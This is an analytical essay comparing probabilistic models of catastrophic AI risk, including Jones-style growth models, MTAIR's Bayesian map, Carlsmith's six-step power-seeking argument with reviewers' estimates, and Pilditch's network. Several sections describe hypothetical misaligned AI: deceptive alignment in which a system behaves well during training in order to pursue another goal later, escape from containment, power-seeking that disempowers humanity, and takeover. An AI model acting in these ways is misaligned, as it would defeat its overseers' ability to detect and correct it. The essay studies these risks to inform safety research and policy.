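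Long-term survival is possible in this model only if γ is above 1 and β is larger than α. The second condition lets a society reduce the hazard without consuming less. If γ is 1 or below, extra consumption stays so attractive that society never spends enough on safety. The same high γ that makes Jones's planner reluctant to gamble makes a rich society in this model willing to spend on protection.

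In the simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year, and the hazard is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years. The chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. After the peak, the hazard eventually falls by 0.4% a year, so most of the remaining risk lies more than a century away. The simulation shows how wealth could make the world safer over several generations, but it has little bearing on a takeoff that lasts a few years.

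The result is also less certain when danger comes from developing a technology instead of having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this transition risk proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, each step carries the same risk at any speed, as in Jones's first model, so only a decision to stop changes the total risk. Without a policy response, faster progress adds risk if ζ is above 1. Once society is spending on safety, the threshold rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in their simulation, because faster progress prompts more caution. They admit that their formula overstates this effect, since it lets one safety measure cover any number of simultaneous experiments. In the revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually above zero and may well be high.

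According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier draft tied the hazard to consumption, while technology plausibly drives the worst risks. The 2024 version ties the hazard to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it withstands the criticism. A commenter in the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* raised the harder problem that fear of losing to a rival can push countries into dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. The model has a single planner who chooses the best policy, so it doesn't include this rivalry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

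### What the hazard rate hides

A hazard of 1% a year could mean that alignment is easy but accidents happen, or that alignment is hard but inspectors catch most dangerous systems before release. These situations call for different policies, but Jones's equations represent them identically. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that this literature also takes for granted that misalignment leads to harm, and ignores the incentives a misaligned AI would have to help or harm people.

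Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the risk into four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over decision-making (p₂), that its goals are misaligned (p₃), and that an AI with good goals at first can't correct them later (p₄). The probability of catastrophe is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the result is 19%. If p₁ is 100%, p₂ is 80% and the other two are 10%, the result is 15%. These results are similar, but the chance of a takeover that goes well is 6% in the first case and 65% in the second. This difference matters to a planner because explosive growth requires a takeover in Growiec and Prettner's model. They chose the input values for illustration, and their formula leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse.

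Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates out safety research:

monthly hazard = [h + k × pace] × e^(−S)

The term h is the danger of operating the current model, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger one. Both depend on how capable the AI is. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Gan takes the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A regulator wants to cap the hazard at about 4.9% a month for three companies combined, without delaying any milestone by more than a year.

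Without safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry 57 times the permitted hazard, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research would take 17 of the regulator's 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. A year of pure safety research followed by development at the normal pace keeps both if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. At that minimum, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Nobody has measured this productivity, and Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that regulation would reduce the risk to 40%.

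A risk network could divide the hazard further. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hazard is 3.8% a year if alignment is hard and 0.2% if it is easy, and that both are equally likely. The average is 2%, so Jones's planner, with γ at 2, would never use the AI. Suppose also that there is a safety test that every system passes if alignment is easy and 30% pass if it is hard. After a pass, the chance that alignment is hard falls to 23% and the hazard to about 1%, so the planner would use the AI for a little over four years. The difference between 1% and 2%, which determined whether the planner used the AI in Jones's example, can come entirely from the quality of a test and a rule against releasing systems that fail it. If companies ignore the rule, the hazard returns to 2%.

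To use a network's result in a growth model, a modeller has to convert a probability P over T years into a yearly hazard, which is −ln(1 − P) ÷ T if the hazard is constant. The 8.4% from the three-variable network, spread over ten years, becomes 0.88% a year. But the hazard may be far from constant. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three of the 18 months. For a fast takeoff, it is better to calculate a separate probability at each level of capability and use the growth model to calculate how long AI stays at each level.

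## The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project and its map of the debate

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) mapped many of the disagreements that are not visible in a single hazard rate. The map begins with arguments about the nature of intelligence and ends with several kinds of AI catastrophe. The team drew the structure first and planned to add probabilities later, so the map is mainly useful for seeing which disputes are relevant to which outcomes.

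### Earlier diagrams

In 2016 Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published a fault tree called ASI-PATH in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. It concerns a "seed" AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. Catastrophe requires all six of these conditions:

- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
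- Someone builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails, and the AI gains enough power to dominate the world.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not develop safe goals on its own.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum connected five possible interventions to the events they might affect. Review boards, for example, could stop a risky project or insist on containment. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, and in places they did not specify how events combine. For example, developers can build safety measures into the seed AI beforehand or apply them while it improves itself. The diagram labels this junction "AND/OR?" because Barrett and Baum left open whether goal safety fails only when both approaches fail or when either one does. If each approach had a 50% chance of failing, independently of the other (an invented figure), the AI would end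 up with unsafe goals 25% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second.

Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's 2019 map started from disagreements about AI risk rather than from a disaster. It showed some of the main cruxes, which are questions whose answers would considerably change someone's view of a larger question. MTAIR set out to extend this informal diagram into software that could calculate probabilities. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021) presented a preliminary version in eight forum posts by members of the team, including Cottier. David Manheim led the project with Daniel Eth and Aryeh Englander. A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in 2022.

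### From analogies to takeoff

The map is a network without loops. Its nodes are disputed claims or uncertain quantities, and related nodes form modules, which are smaller networks within the map. The team built the map in Analytica, a program for making decision models.

The module on priors collects arguments from human evolution, human culture, the history of AI, current machine learning and the human brain. For example, if the human neocortex has the same basic design throughout, a fairly simple algorithm may account for much of human intelligence, and AI may be easy to improve. The module has four outputs: how hard it is to improve AI near the human level, whether improvements become rapidly harder beyond that level, whether intelligence has a ceiling not far above it, and whether the main limit on progress is the intelligence of existing systems or something external, such as slow experiments.

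Neuroscientists can investigate whether the neocortex is uniform, but what a uniform neocortex implies for AI is much less certain. The map separates these two questions with a naive Bayes classifier, which compares how probable a piece of evidence would be if AI were easy to improve and if it were hard to improve. The posts give no figures for this, but suppose for illustration that the neocortex has a 60% chance of being uniform in the easy case and 40% in the hard case. Confirming that it is uniform would then raise the probability of the easy case from 50% to 60%.

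The brain module has two other groups of claims, about the small size of the human genome and about how much ability varies between people with the same basic brain design. If all three groups support the same answer equally strongly, the probability rises to 77%. This calculation assumes that the groups are independent of one another, given the answer. If a uniform neocortex and a small genome both reflect the same simple brain design, the calculation counts some of the evidence twice.

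The hardware module estimates how much computing power an AI project could buy, which helps determine arrival dates elsewhere in the map. The next module covers paths to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant human information-processing work. It names six paths, including today's deep learning with ordinary improvements, artificial evolution and emulating a whole human brain, plus a category for anything else. The path matters as well as the date because some dangers later in the map apply only to certain kinds of HLMI.

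In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth describe what happens next, distinguishing a discontinuity from an intelligence explosion. A discontinuity is a sudden jump in capability around the time of HLMI, perhaps because adding one missing component makes all the others work. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI progress until the rate of improvement is almost vertical over a large range. Either can happen without the other, and an explosion may begin only after a period of slower growth.

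Martin and Eth use these distinctions to summarize the public views of two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson, and a generic sceptic:

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity around HLMI? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth after HLMI | Accelerates, with no significant doublings on the way | Accelerates, after complete doublings of about a year | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles over years or longer |
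| Many comparably powerful systems? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion, but they disagree about whether one project would be far ahead of the rest. A risk network that took from a takeoff model only whether an explosion occurs would leave out the size of the leading project's advantage, which affects how a catastrophe could happen.

### From learned goals to catastrophe

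The module on learned optimization covers goals that training produces by accident. Researchers call a trained system a mesa-optimizer if it searches for ways to reach a goal. If every door in its training mazes is red, including the exit, the system might learn to look for red doors instead of exits. It would then do well in training and go wrong in a maze with different doors.

Such a failure has four steps in the map: HLMI contains a mesa-optimizer, its goal matches the intended goal only under training conditions, the mismatch is dangerous, and people fail to stop deployment. Whether the first step happens depends on how HLMI is built. Deep learning can produce a mesa-optimizer, but copying a human brain does not involve the kind of training that would. Deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later, makes the last two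 steps more likely, because the system is dangerous and its good behaviour hides this from the people who could stop it.

Research can prevent misalignment in two ways. Researchers may learn how to align HLMI before it arrives, or people may correct its faults as they appear. Correction is easier if the system accepts changes and if progress is slow enough for people to notice problems in time.

The safety-agendas module is much less complete than the others. Its most detailed part covers iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal to supervise each stronger AI with help from teams of existing ones. In the map, the proposal works only if the research is ready before HLMI, the resulting systems can compete with less safe ones, and every system that does as well as possible in training has acceptable intentions. The team used a simpler placeholder for research on the theory of reliable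 agents because people did not agree on what the dispute was about. Transparency research, which studies what happens inside AI systems, supports several other approaches, so it did not fit a structure that gives each agenda a separate path.

The final modules divide catastrophes by whether anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to overcome all opposition. A misaligned HLMI with this advantage can cause a catastrophe directly, and people could use a technically aligned HLMI to do the same. If no one gains this advantage, people might gradually lose control to many systems that pursue flawed targets, or a sudden shock might cause power-seeking systems to fail together. Competition could also destroy most of what people value, even if every system does what its owner wants. The map does not model what happens after these points of no return.

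### One claim followed to the end

The claim that AI improvements do not become rapidly harder to find beyond the human level concerns roughly the same question as the AI Futures Project's comparison of β with m.

If the claim is true, an intelligence explosion is more likely, although an explosion also requires that intelligence has no nearby ceiling and that slow physical processes do not hold up progress. An explosion then raises the risk by leaving people less time to correct a misaligned system and by widening the leading project's advantage over its rivals. Both effects lead to the node for a catastrophe caused by a misaligned HLMI.

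Invented numbers show how the route works. Assume that HLMI arrives and that any misaligned system able to take over does so.

| | With an explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody aligns HLMI beforehand | 50% | 50% |
| People fail to correct it afterwards | 60% | 30% |
| The leading project gains a decisive advantage | 50% | 20% |
| **Catastrophe by this route** | **15%** | **3%** |

Suppose the other conditions for an explosion have a 70% chance of holding. Someone certain that the claim is true would then put the risk at 11.4%, while someone certain that it is false would put it at 3%. The claim is a crux here because it changes the risk almost fourfold.

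The evidence about the neocortex matters far less. If it raises the probability of the claim from 50% to 60%, the risk rises only from 7.2% to 8.0%. Two people could therefore disagree about the neocortex and still give similar estimates of the risk of catastrophe. They can use the map to find this out, but only after someone has added numbers to it.

The example also shows why takeoff has to be a separate variable. At the starting probability of 50%, the overall chance of a misaligned HLMI is about 20%, and the overall chance of a decisive advantage is 30.5%. Multiplying them gives 6.2%, which underestimates the chance of both happening together, because both are most likely in the same futures.

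### What the arrows cannot tell a policymaker

Martin and Eth write that the map is "not a causal model per se". It uses the same kind of arrow for causal and purely evidential relationships.

One arrow runs from the arrival date of HLMI to the number of breakthroughs still needed. It makes sense as evidence, because an early date suggests that few breakthroughs remain, but the causation runs the other way, since the number of missing breakthroughs helps determine the date. "Few" tentatively means at most two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs, compared with about three major paradigms in AI so far. When fewer breakthroughs remain, each one contributes more, and the last one is more likely to cause a sudden jump.

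Suppose a government is considering a treaty that would delay HLMI by ten years. When an analyst enters the later date, the map raises the number of breakthroughs needed and lowers the chance of a sudden jump. The lower chance is an error, because the treaty would delay HLMI without changing how many breakthroughs it needs. A delay might still reduce the risk by giving safety researchers more time, but the analyst cannot separate that effect from the error by looking at the final probability.

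Analysts usually represent an intervention by deleting the arrows into the variable it sets. Deleting the arrows into the date would not solve the problem, because the misleading arrow leads out of the date. The analyst would first have to reverse that arrow and write new probability tables, and would also have to check every other arrow on the route from the treaty to the catastrophe for the same problem.

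The map can still help with forecasting. If a compute-centric model gives an early date for HLMI, a user can treat that as evidence that few breakthroughs remain. But the team also hoped to use the map to compare investments in safety research. If funders give more when alignment looks hard, well-funded research may appear less effective than it is.

### Governance and deployment

Governance affects only a few parts of the map:

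- A race between companies or governments increases spending on AI, as does a large government project.
- Overseers who discover a dangerous system also have to coordinate to stop it.
- Governments, laws, norms or rival AI systems may prevent a leading project from gaining a decisive advantage.
- A "fire alarm", meaning a signal that makes it acceptable for everyone to act on the danger, may speed up safety research before HLMI arrives.

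The team originally planned to include governance proposals alongside technical research, but it modeled only technical agendas. The model has no node for an international agreement never to build HLMI, even though the team acknowledged that such an agreement would prevent misaligned HLMI altogether.

The map covers deployment in even less detail, mainly as the failure to stop a system that is already unsafe. It does not distinguish a limited trial from a worldwide release, and it has no choice nodes like ASI-PATH's review boards. To study a rule that requires inspections before release, a user would have to add the rule, the quality of the inspections and the companies' response to them.

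Because the map does not allow loops, it also handles feedback badly. The team acknowledged this problem, including for the effect of early AI on economic growth and the effect of hardware spending on hardware prices.

### What the team finished

By the end of the 2021 posts, the team had a structure for most of the debate but had not collected experts' probabilities. It also listed several simplifications in the modules on loss of control. The logic is too binary, and the map leaves out both recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds in which some HLMI systems are aligned and others are not. The 2022 summary report describes an initial software version that can accept probabilities, and a numerical model followed in 2023.

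The team planned to use data where they existed and expert estimates elsewhere, then run a Monte Carlo simulation. Users would be able to replace any estimate with their own. The team also wanted to record how confident experts were in their probabilities, and to include doubts about the whole exercise, such as the unreliability of long-range forecasts and the chance that the map's structure is wrong.

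The team started with definitions rather than numerical estimates, because experts' dates for HLMI are not comparable if they mean different things by the term, and someone who has never thought about mesa-optimizers cannot usefully estimate how likely they are. It adapted pile sorting, a method from sociology and anthropology. An expert receives cards with terms from AI safety, groups them in any way that seems useful, and explains the groups to an interviewer. The expert can add missing terms or put copies of a card in several groups. At the time of the posts, the team had tested the method internally but had not tried it on outside experts or found a concise way to present the results.

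Combining the experts' numbers would have been difficult too. One option was to run the model on a weighted average of their opinions. Suppose one expert gives an intelligence explosion a 90% chance, and catastrophe a 10% chance if it happens. Another gives 10% and 90%. Each puts the risk from an explosion at 9%, but averaging their answers at each node gives 50% × 50%, or 25%. Running the model separately for each expert and comparing the results is safer, and also shows where they disagree.

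### Extracting networks with language models

Building a map by hand is slow, and MTAIR needed a large team. In a master's thesis in philosophy and economics, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) used language models for much of this work. The system, AMTAIR, turns a text about AI risk into a Bayesian network in two stages.

In the first stage, a language model lists the variables in the text and what causes what. The output is an indented outline in a format called ArgDown, with the causes of each effect listed beneath it. Software then turns the outline into questions, one for every probability the network needs. In the second stage, a language model answers these questions, using the author's numbers where available and otherwise interpreting phrases such as "very likely". The result is in an extended format that Meyer calls BayesDown.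 Conventional software then builds and displays the network. An expert can correct the structure between the two stages.

The thesis chapter *AMTAIR* describes a trial on three sentences: rain makes the grass wet, a sprinkler also makes it wet, and people usually do not run the sprinkler when it rains. The network needs seven probabilities, and the text contains none. "Usually" became a 1% chance that the sprinkler is on when it rains, which is a much stronger claim. The 20% chance of rain and the 40% chance that the sprinkler is on in dry weather have no basis in the text.

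The results also contain an arithmetic mistake. The table gives the overall probability of wet grass as 32.2% and of the sprinkler being on as 44.8%. The table's own conditional probabilities imply 45.3% for wet grass and 32.2% for the sprinkler, so the two figures are swapped and one is slightly off. The chapter cites the probabilities adding up to 100% as a sign of coherence, but this check cannot detect a swap. Recalculating each variable from its parents would have caught it.

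Meyer's larger trial used the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. MTAIR had also used this argument in a demonstration, according to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, another chapter of the thesis. AMTAIR produced a network of 23 variables and 29 arrows, and Meyer reports that a task that takes weeks by hand took minutes. The trial shows that the system can handle a long and complicated argument. It is harder to establish whether the network matches what Carlsmith meant. A good test would be to compare it with networks that several people had drawn independently from the same text. Meyer calls the validation preliminary and leaves a comprehensive version to future work. The chapter's remarks on accuracy and speed are largely expectations rather than measurements.

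When a text doesn't give a probability, AMTAIR assumes maximum uncertainty, which means 50% for a yes-or-no variable. In the three-variable network used earlier, catastrophe had a 1% chance if alignment was easy and the company held its system back. If the source text had omitted that number, the default would have raised it to 50% and the overall risk from 8.4% to 13.3%. The chapter calls such defaults conservative, but this one would have increased the estimated risk by more than half.

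The instructions to the language model also require every arrow to be causal. An author who writes that short timelines imply few remaining breakthroughs is describing evidence, but AMTAIR could easily represent the claim as cause and effect. AMTAIR also has to remove any feedback loop from the argument.

Different runs on the same text can produce different networks. Meyer treats this as useful in his instructions, because agreement between runs may show where an author is clear, and disagreement may show where the text is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, since a language model can misread a passage the same way every time. Current models are much stronger than the GPT-4 and Claude versions Meyer used and would probably misread less, but they still could not recover a probability that an author never had in mind.

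## Turning a chain or network of claims into a probability of catastrophe

For AMTAIR's larger trial, Meyer used an argument from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) that already had probabilities attached. Carlsmith splits one route to catastrophe into six propositions, estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities.

The argument is about APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or persuasion. It makes plans to reach objectives, and it can predict what it could gain from having power over people.

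| By 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | All rows so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
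| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | **5.1%** |

The probabilities are conditional, so multiplying them doesn't require the propositions to be independent. For example, the 65% probability of trillion-dollar damage applies only if misaligned systems are tempting to deploy.

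The two 40% figures lower the total most. On alignment, Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to remove many power-seeking tendencies by training against the ones they observe, and that ordinary testing should reveal many problems before release. On disempowerment, he notes that a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. A disaster of that size falls far short of humanity losing control of the world, and governments might respond in time to prevent that.

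Carlsmith calls the numbers unstable. The total runs from about 1% with low-end inputs to about 40% with high-end inputs. The total is also a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, since it leaves out cases where a company releases a dangerous system by accident, or builds one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for these.

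Long chains are also prone to a bias that critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each added step lowers the total. Six steps at 90% each give 53%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened and to adjust the probabilities of later ones to match. As a partial check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%. The agreement with the longer version is weak evidence, because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent across the versions.

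In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total estimate to over 10%, without giving new figures for the six steps. Doubling either the probability that alignment is hard or the probability of disempowerment would be enough to explain the increase. The first change would be a reason to fund more alignment research, and the second to get better at stopping dangerous systems after release.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

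Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, collected reviews from people who had thought about AI risk. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. These six reviewers cover most of that range:

| Reviewer | APS possible | Incentives | Alignment hard | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
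| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The anonymous reviewer and Wallace agree on the total probability of catastrophe but disagree on most of the estimates behind it. The anonymous reviewer expects APS systems by 2070 and expects alignment to be hard, but thinks warning incidents and corrections will prevent very costly failures. Wallace doubts that anyone will build APS systems by then, but thinks such failures are nearly certain if the first three propositions hold. Wallace's total would therefore rise about tenfold if someone announced an APS system tomorrow, while the anonymous reviewer's would hardly change.

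Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, well below his overall 65%. He was one of the reviewers who raised the multiple-stage fallacy. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares instead uses the three-premise version. He gives the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and says that even this seems a bit low. Most of the remaining chance of survival comes from the possibility that AI will arrive later than he expects.

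A group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, answered the same questions in 2023. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three propositions and much lower ones to the rest, including only 5% for disempowerment. Their overall estimate was 1%, but their six group figures multiply to 0.2%, so the answer depends on whether the individual forecasts are combined before or after multiplying.

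### The 2023 Analytica model

MTAIR's first numerical model covers Carlsmith's chain and some general arguments about whether to trust it, but not all of the project's earlier map. Users can enter their own six probabilities or select the reviewers' estimates.

The model can also represent second-order uncertainty by fitting a logit-normal distribution to the reviewers' answers on each question. The logit of a probability p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, about 2.2 for 90% and about 4.6 for 99%. The model converts the answers to logits, measures how widely they vary, and draws new values from a bell curve with the same variance. Converting those values back always gives a probability between 0 and 1. The step from 1% to 0.1% is also large on the logit scale, which is appropriate when reviewers disagree by factors of a thousand.

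The published results depend heavily on two settings, which are whose estimates to use as medians and how much spread to add:

| Medians | Spread | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewers | None | 9.15% |
| All reviewers | Fitted to the reviewers | 10% chance that it exceeds 17%, 5% chance that it exceeds 27% |
| Carlsmith | None | 5% |
| Carlsmith | Widest plotted | Median about 0.75%, mean only slightly below 5% |

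Another chart, which also uses the reviewers' spread, shows a median below 1% and a 10% chance of exceeding 15%. Its description doesn't specify which reviewers supplied the medians, so it can't be compared directly with the second row.

The median of the reviewers' own overall estimates is under 3%, so the model's 9.15% is not a typical reviewer's opinion. Multiplying the median answers to each question gives about 10%, and the model's figure probably comes from a similar calculation. Most of the sceptics doubted one or two steps, but they doubted different ones, so the median at each step leaves out most of their doubts.

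The project also let users weigh the chain against "outside views", which judge a forecast by comparing it with similar cases. One is that humans displaced other species through intelligence and that a more intelligent AI could do the same to humans. Others are based on the poor record of past predictions of extinction, or of long-range forecasts generally. The project's explanation for that record is "sleepwalk bias", the tendency of forecasters to underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster once they see it coming.

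A user rates how strongly the outside views support catastrophe and decides how much weight to give them. Suppose the chain gives 9% and the outside views give 1%. Weighting the chain three times as heavily as the outside views gives an average of 7%, and weighting them equally gives 5%. The model's default gives the chain more weight, but participants in a later workshop on the model preferred equal weights. There is no data for calculating the right weight. Outside views can also repeat doubts that a reviewer has already included in the six probabilities, and Carlsmith had tried to include such doubts in his.

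### Why the median falls and the mean does not

In the Carlsmith rows of the model's results, adding uncertainty cuts the median from 5% to 0.75%, but knowing less about AI does not make the world safer.

If a chain has two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the other, then the four equally likely combinations have products of 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. The median product is 0.09, while the mean is 0.25, the same result as ignoring the uncertainty and multiplying 0.5 by 0.5.

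The median falls because one low value makes the whole product low, even when the other is high. The mean stays the same because the product of two high values, though rare, is much larger than the other products. With six such steps the gap is much wider, with a mean of 1.6% and a median of 0.07%.

The mean is the right summary for the question "how likely is a catastrophe?" If we picked one of the four combinations at random and then drew the outcome using that combination's probability of catastrophe, a catastrophe would happen 25% of the time. The median instead gives the level that the true risk is as likely to be above as below.

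The general rule for two uncertain probabilities x and y is

mean of xy = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y

The covariance is zero if the two probabilities are independent. If they rise and fall together, it is positive and the mean of the product goes up. Suppose both steps have a probability of 0.1 or both have 0.9, with equal chance, perhaps because both depend on how competent governments are. The product is then either 0.01 or 0.81, and its mean is 0.41. The Analytica model draws its six inputs independently, so it leaves out this effect. Its mean output falls slightly as the spread of the inputs widens only because the model holds each input's median fixed instead of its mean.

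The effect on the median also reverses if survival is the outcome that needs several steps, so the same lack of knowledge makes the world appear more dangerous. Suppose humanity survives only if two things go right, each with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9. The median chance of survival is then 9%, so the median risk is 91%, compared with a mean of 75%.

### Did uncertainty "dissolve" AI risk?

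In 2022 a health economist who writes as Froolow used the falling median to argue that the risk from out-of-control AI is almost ten times lower than most experts think. The method came from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of alien civilizations in such a large universe.

Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as fully or marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's chain, except that they had no 2070 deadline and separated an AI that escapes control from one that somebody deliberately uses to destroy humanity. Froolow then simulated 5,000 forecasts, picking one respondent's answer at random for each question. The risk was below 3% in just over half of the forecasts and 50% or more in about 5% of them.

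The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. The calculation converts each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n forecasts, and converts the result back to a probability. In the two-step example, this method gives 12.5%, half the actual probability of 25%.

Froolow later gave simple means too, along with results that keep each respondent's answers together:

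| | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Most of the apparent fall in risk comes from the choice of average. With the simple mean, the mixed forecasts still give 9.6%. The fall from 17.3% to 9.6% comes mainly from the mixing, which separates the answers of people who were pessimistic at every step, although missing answers may account for some of it. Mixing may remove a bias if those people are pessimistic by temperament, but if they have noticed something that makes every step more likely, such as an incompetent world, it discards that information.

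There is a separate case for using the geometric mean of odds to pool different people's forecasts, and this method has done better than the simple mean in some large comparisons. Someone could therefore defend 2.3% as the respondents' pooled opinion. But the low figure would then depend on a pooling rule that nobody has been able to test on questions like this one, not on any discovery about uncertainty.

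The method works for the Fermi paradox because the question there is a different one, whether humanity is alone. The usual calculation multiplies several uncertain factors to estimate how many civilizations exist. The average can be large even if most combinations of those factors produce no civilizations, because a few produce billions. The chance that humanity is alone depends on the share of combinations that produce none, and that share does grow with uncertainty.

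Froolow's distribution is more useful for deciding what to investigate. Non-experts gave roughly even odds that people could correct a misbehaving AI, while experts gave about one in four. This difference accounted for almost all of the gap between the groups' overall estimates. Better evidence on that step could shift many people's estimates substantially in either direction.

### Adding causes to the chain

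All these calculations keep Carlsmith's structure. Pilditch, a specialist in modelling complex inference, argued that the structure itself causes errors, because real events have several causes and some causes affect more than one step.

His toy example starts with a 30% chance that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) is feasible. If it is, somebody builds it with probability 80%, so the chance that AGI exists is 24%. Pilditch then adds a second cause, a 60% chance that people have an incentive to build it. With an incentive, somebody builds a feasible AGI with probability 90%, and without one, only 5%. The total becomes

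30% × 60% × 90% + 30% × 40% × 5% = 16.8%

Pilditch concludes that leaving out incentives caused an overestimate, but that is true here only because the two sets of numbers differ. The new ones imply a 56% chance that somebody builds a feasible AGI, rather than 80%, and a two-step chain using 56% would also give 16.8%. If the chance of an incentive were 95%, adding it would have raised the total to almost 26%. Extra causes don't lower a probability by themselves, but adding them makes the modeller check whether an estimate such as 80% was reasonable.

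A shared cause creates a more serious problem, as takeoff did in the example from MTAIR's map. Suppose the incentive also affects deployment, with an invented probability of 90% if the incentive exists and 10% if it doesn't. Multiplying the overall chance of building AGI by the overall chance of deploying it gives 9.7%, but the correct chance of both is 14.6%. A chain can give the correct answer if it uses 87% for the chance of deployment given that AGI has been built, but few people could arrive at that figure without working through the network.

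A chain can also combine very different situations into one probability. Participants in the workshop on MTAIR's model pointed out that some APS systems might be aligned even if alignment is hard, and that these might help defend against the others. To estimate the chance of trillion-dollar damage, a reviewer has to average over worlds with such defenders, worlds where earlier incidents have prompted a strong response, and worlds where one system takes over without warning. A system that gained power legally might also disempower humanity without causing a trillion dollars of damage, and the chain would leave that outcome out.

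### Pilditch's full network

Pilditch's network has 11 variables, ending in a catastrophe caused by misaligned AGI. A program runs it for each future year with 10,000 random draws of the inputs.

| | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has built AGI | 31.6% | 58.1% |
| Misaligned AGI causes a catastrophe | 1.68% (± 1.25 points) | 6.53% (± 4.32 points) |
| The same, if somebody has built AGI | 5.32% (± 3.42 points) | 11.22% (± 6.86 points) |

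The ranges are one standard deviation either way and reflect only the uncertainty that Pilditch put into the inputs. Five variables have no parents, and these are their central values for 2070:

- Enough affordable computing power exists to build AGI: 65%.
- Somebody has a workable design: 65%.
- The people deploying it can't recognize its dangerous features: 50%.
- They don't understand the system they are connecting it to well enough to notice misuse: 40%.
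- That system gives the AGI enough control over the world to cause a catastrophe: 20%.

Given a workable design, the probability that the AGI has a misaligned goal is 60% or 80%, depending on how well the people deploying it understand their own systems. The same two figures apply to whether it can escape human control. A catastrophe requires that somebody has built the AGI and that it has a misaligned goal, escapes control and has sufficient power. If all four conditions hold, the probability of catastrophe is 95% when people want to use the AGI and 10% when they don't.

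A hand calculation with the central values gives a risk of 1.6% for 2070, close enough to the simulation's result to show that the last of the five inputs matters most. The risk is directly proportional to that input, which is set at 20%, so doubling it doubles the risk. Pilditch acknowledges arguments that the world's systems are already highly vulnerable and recommends more research on this input.

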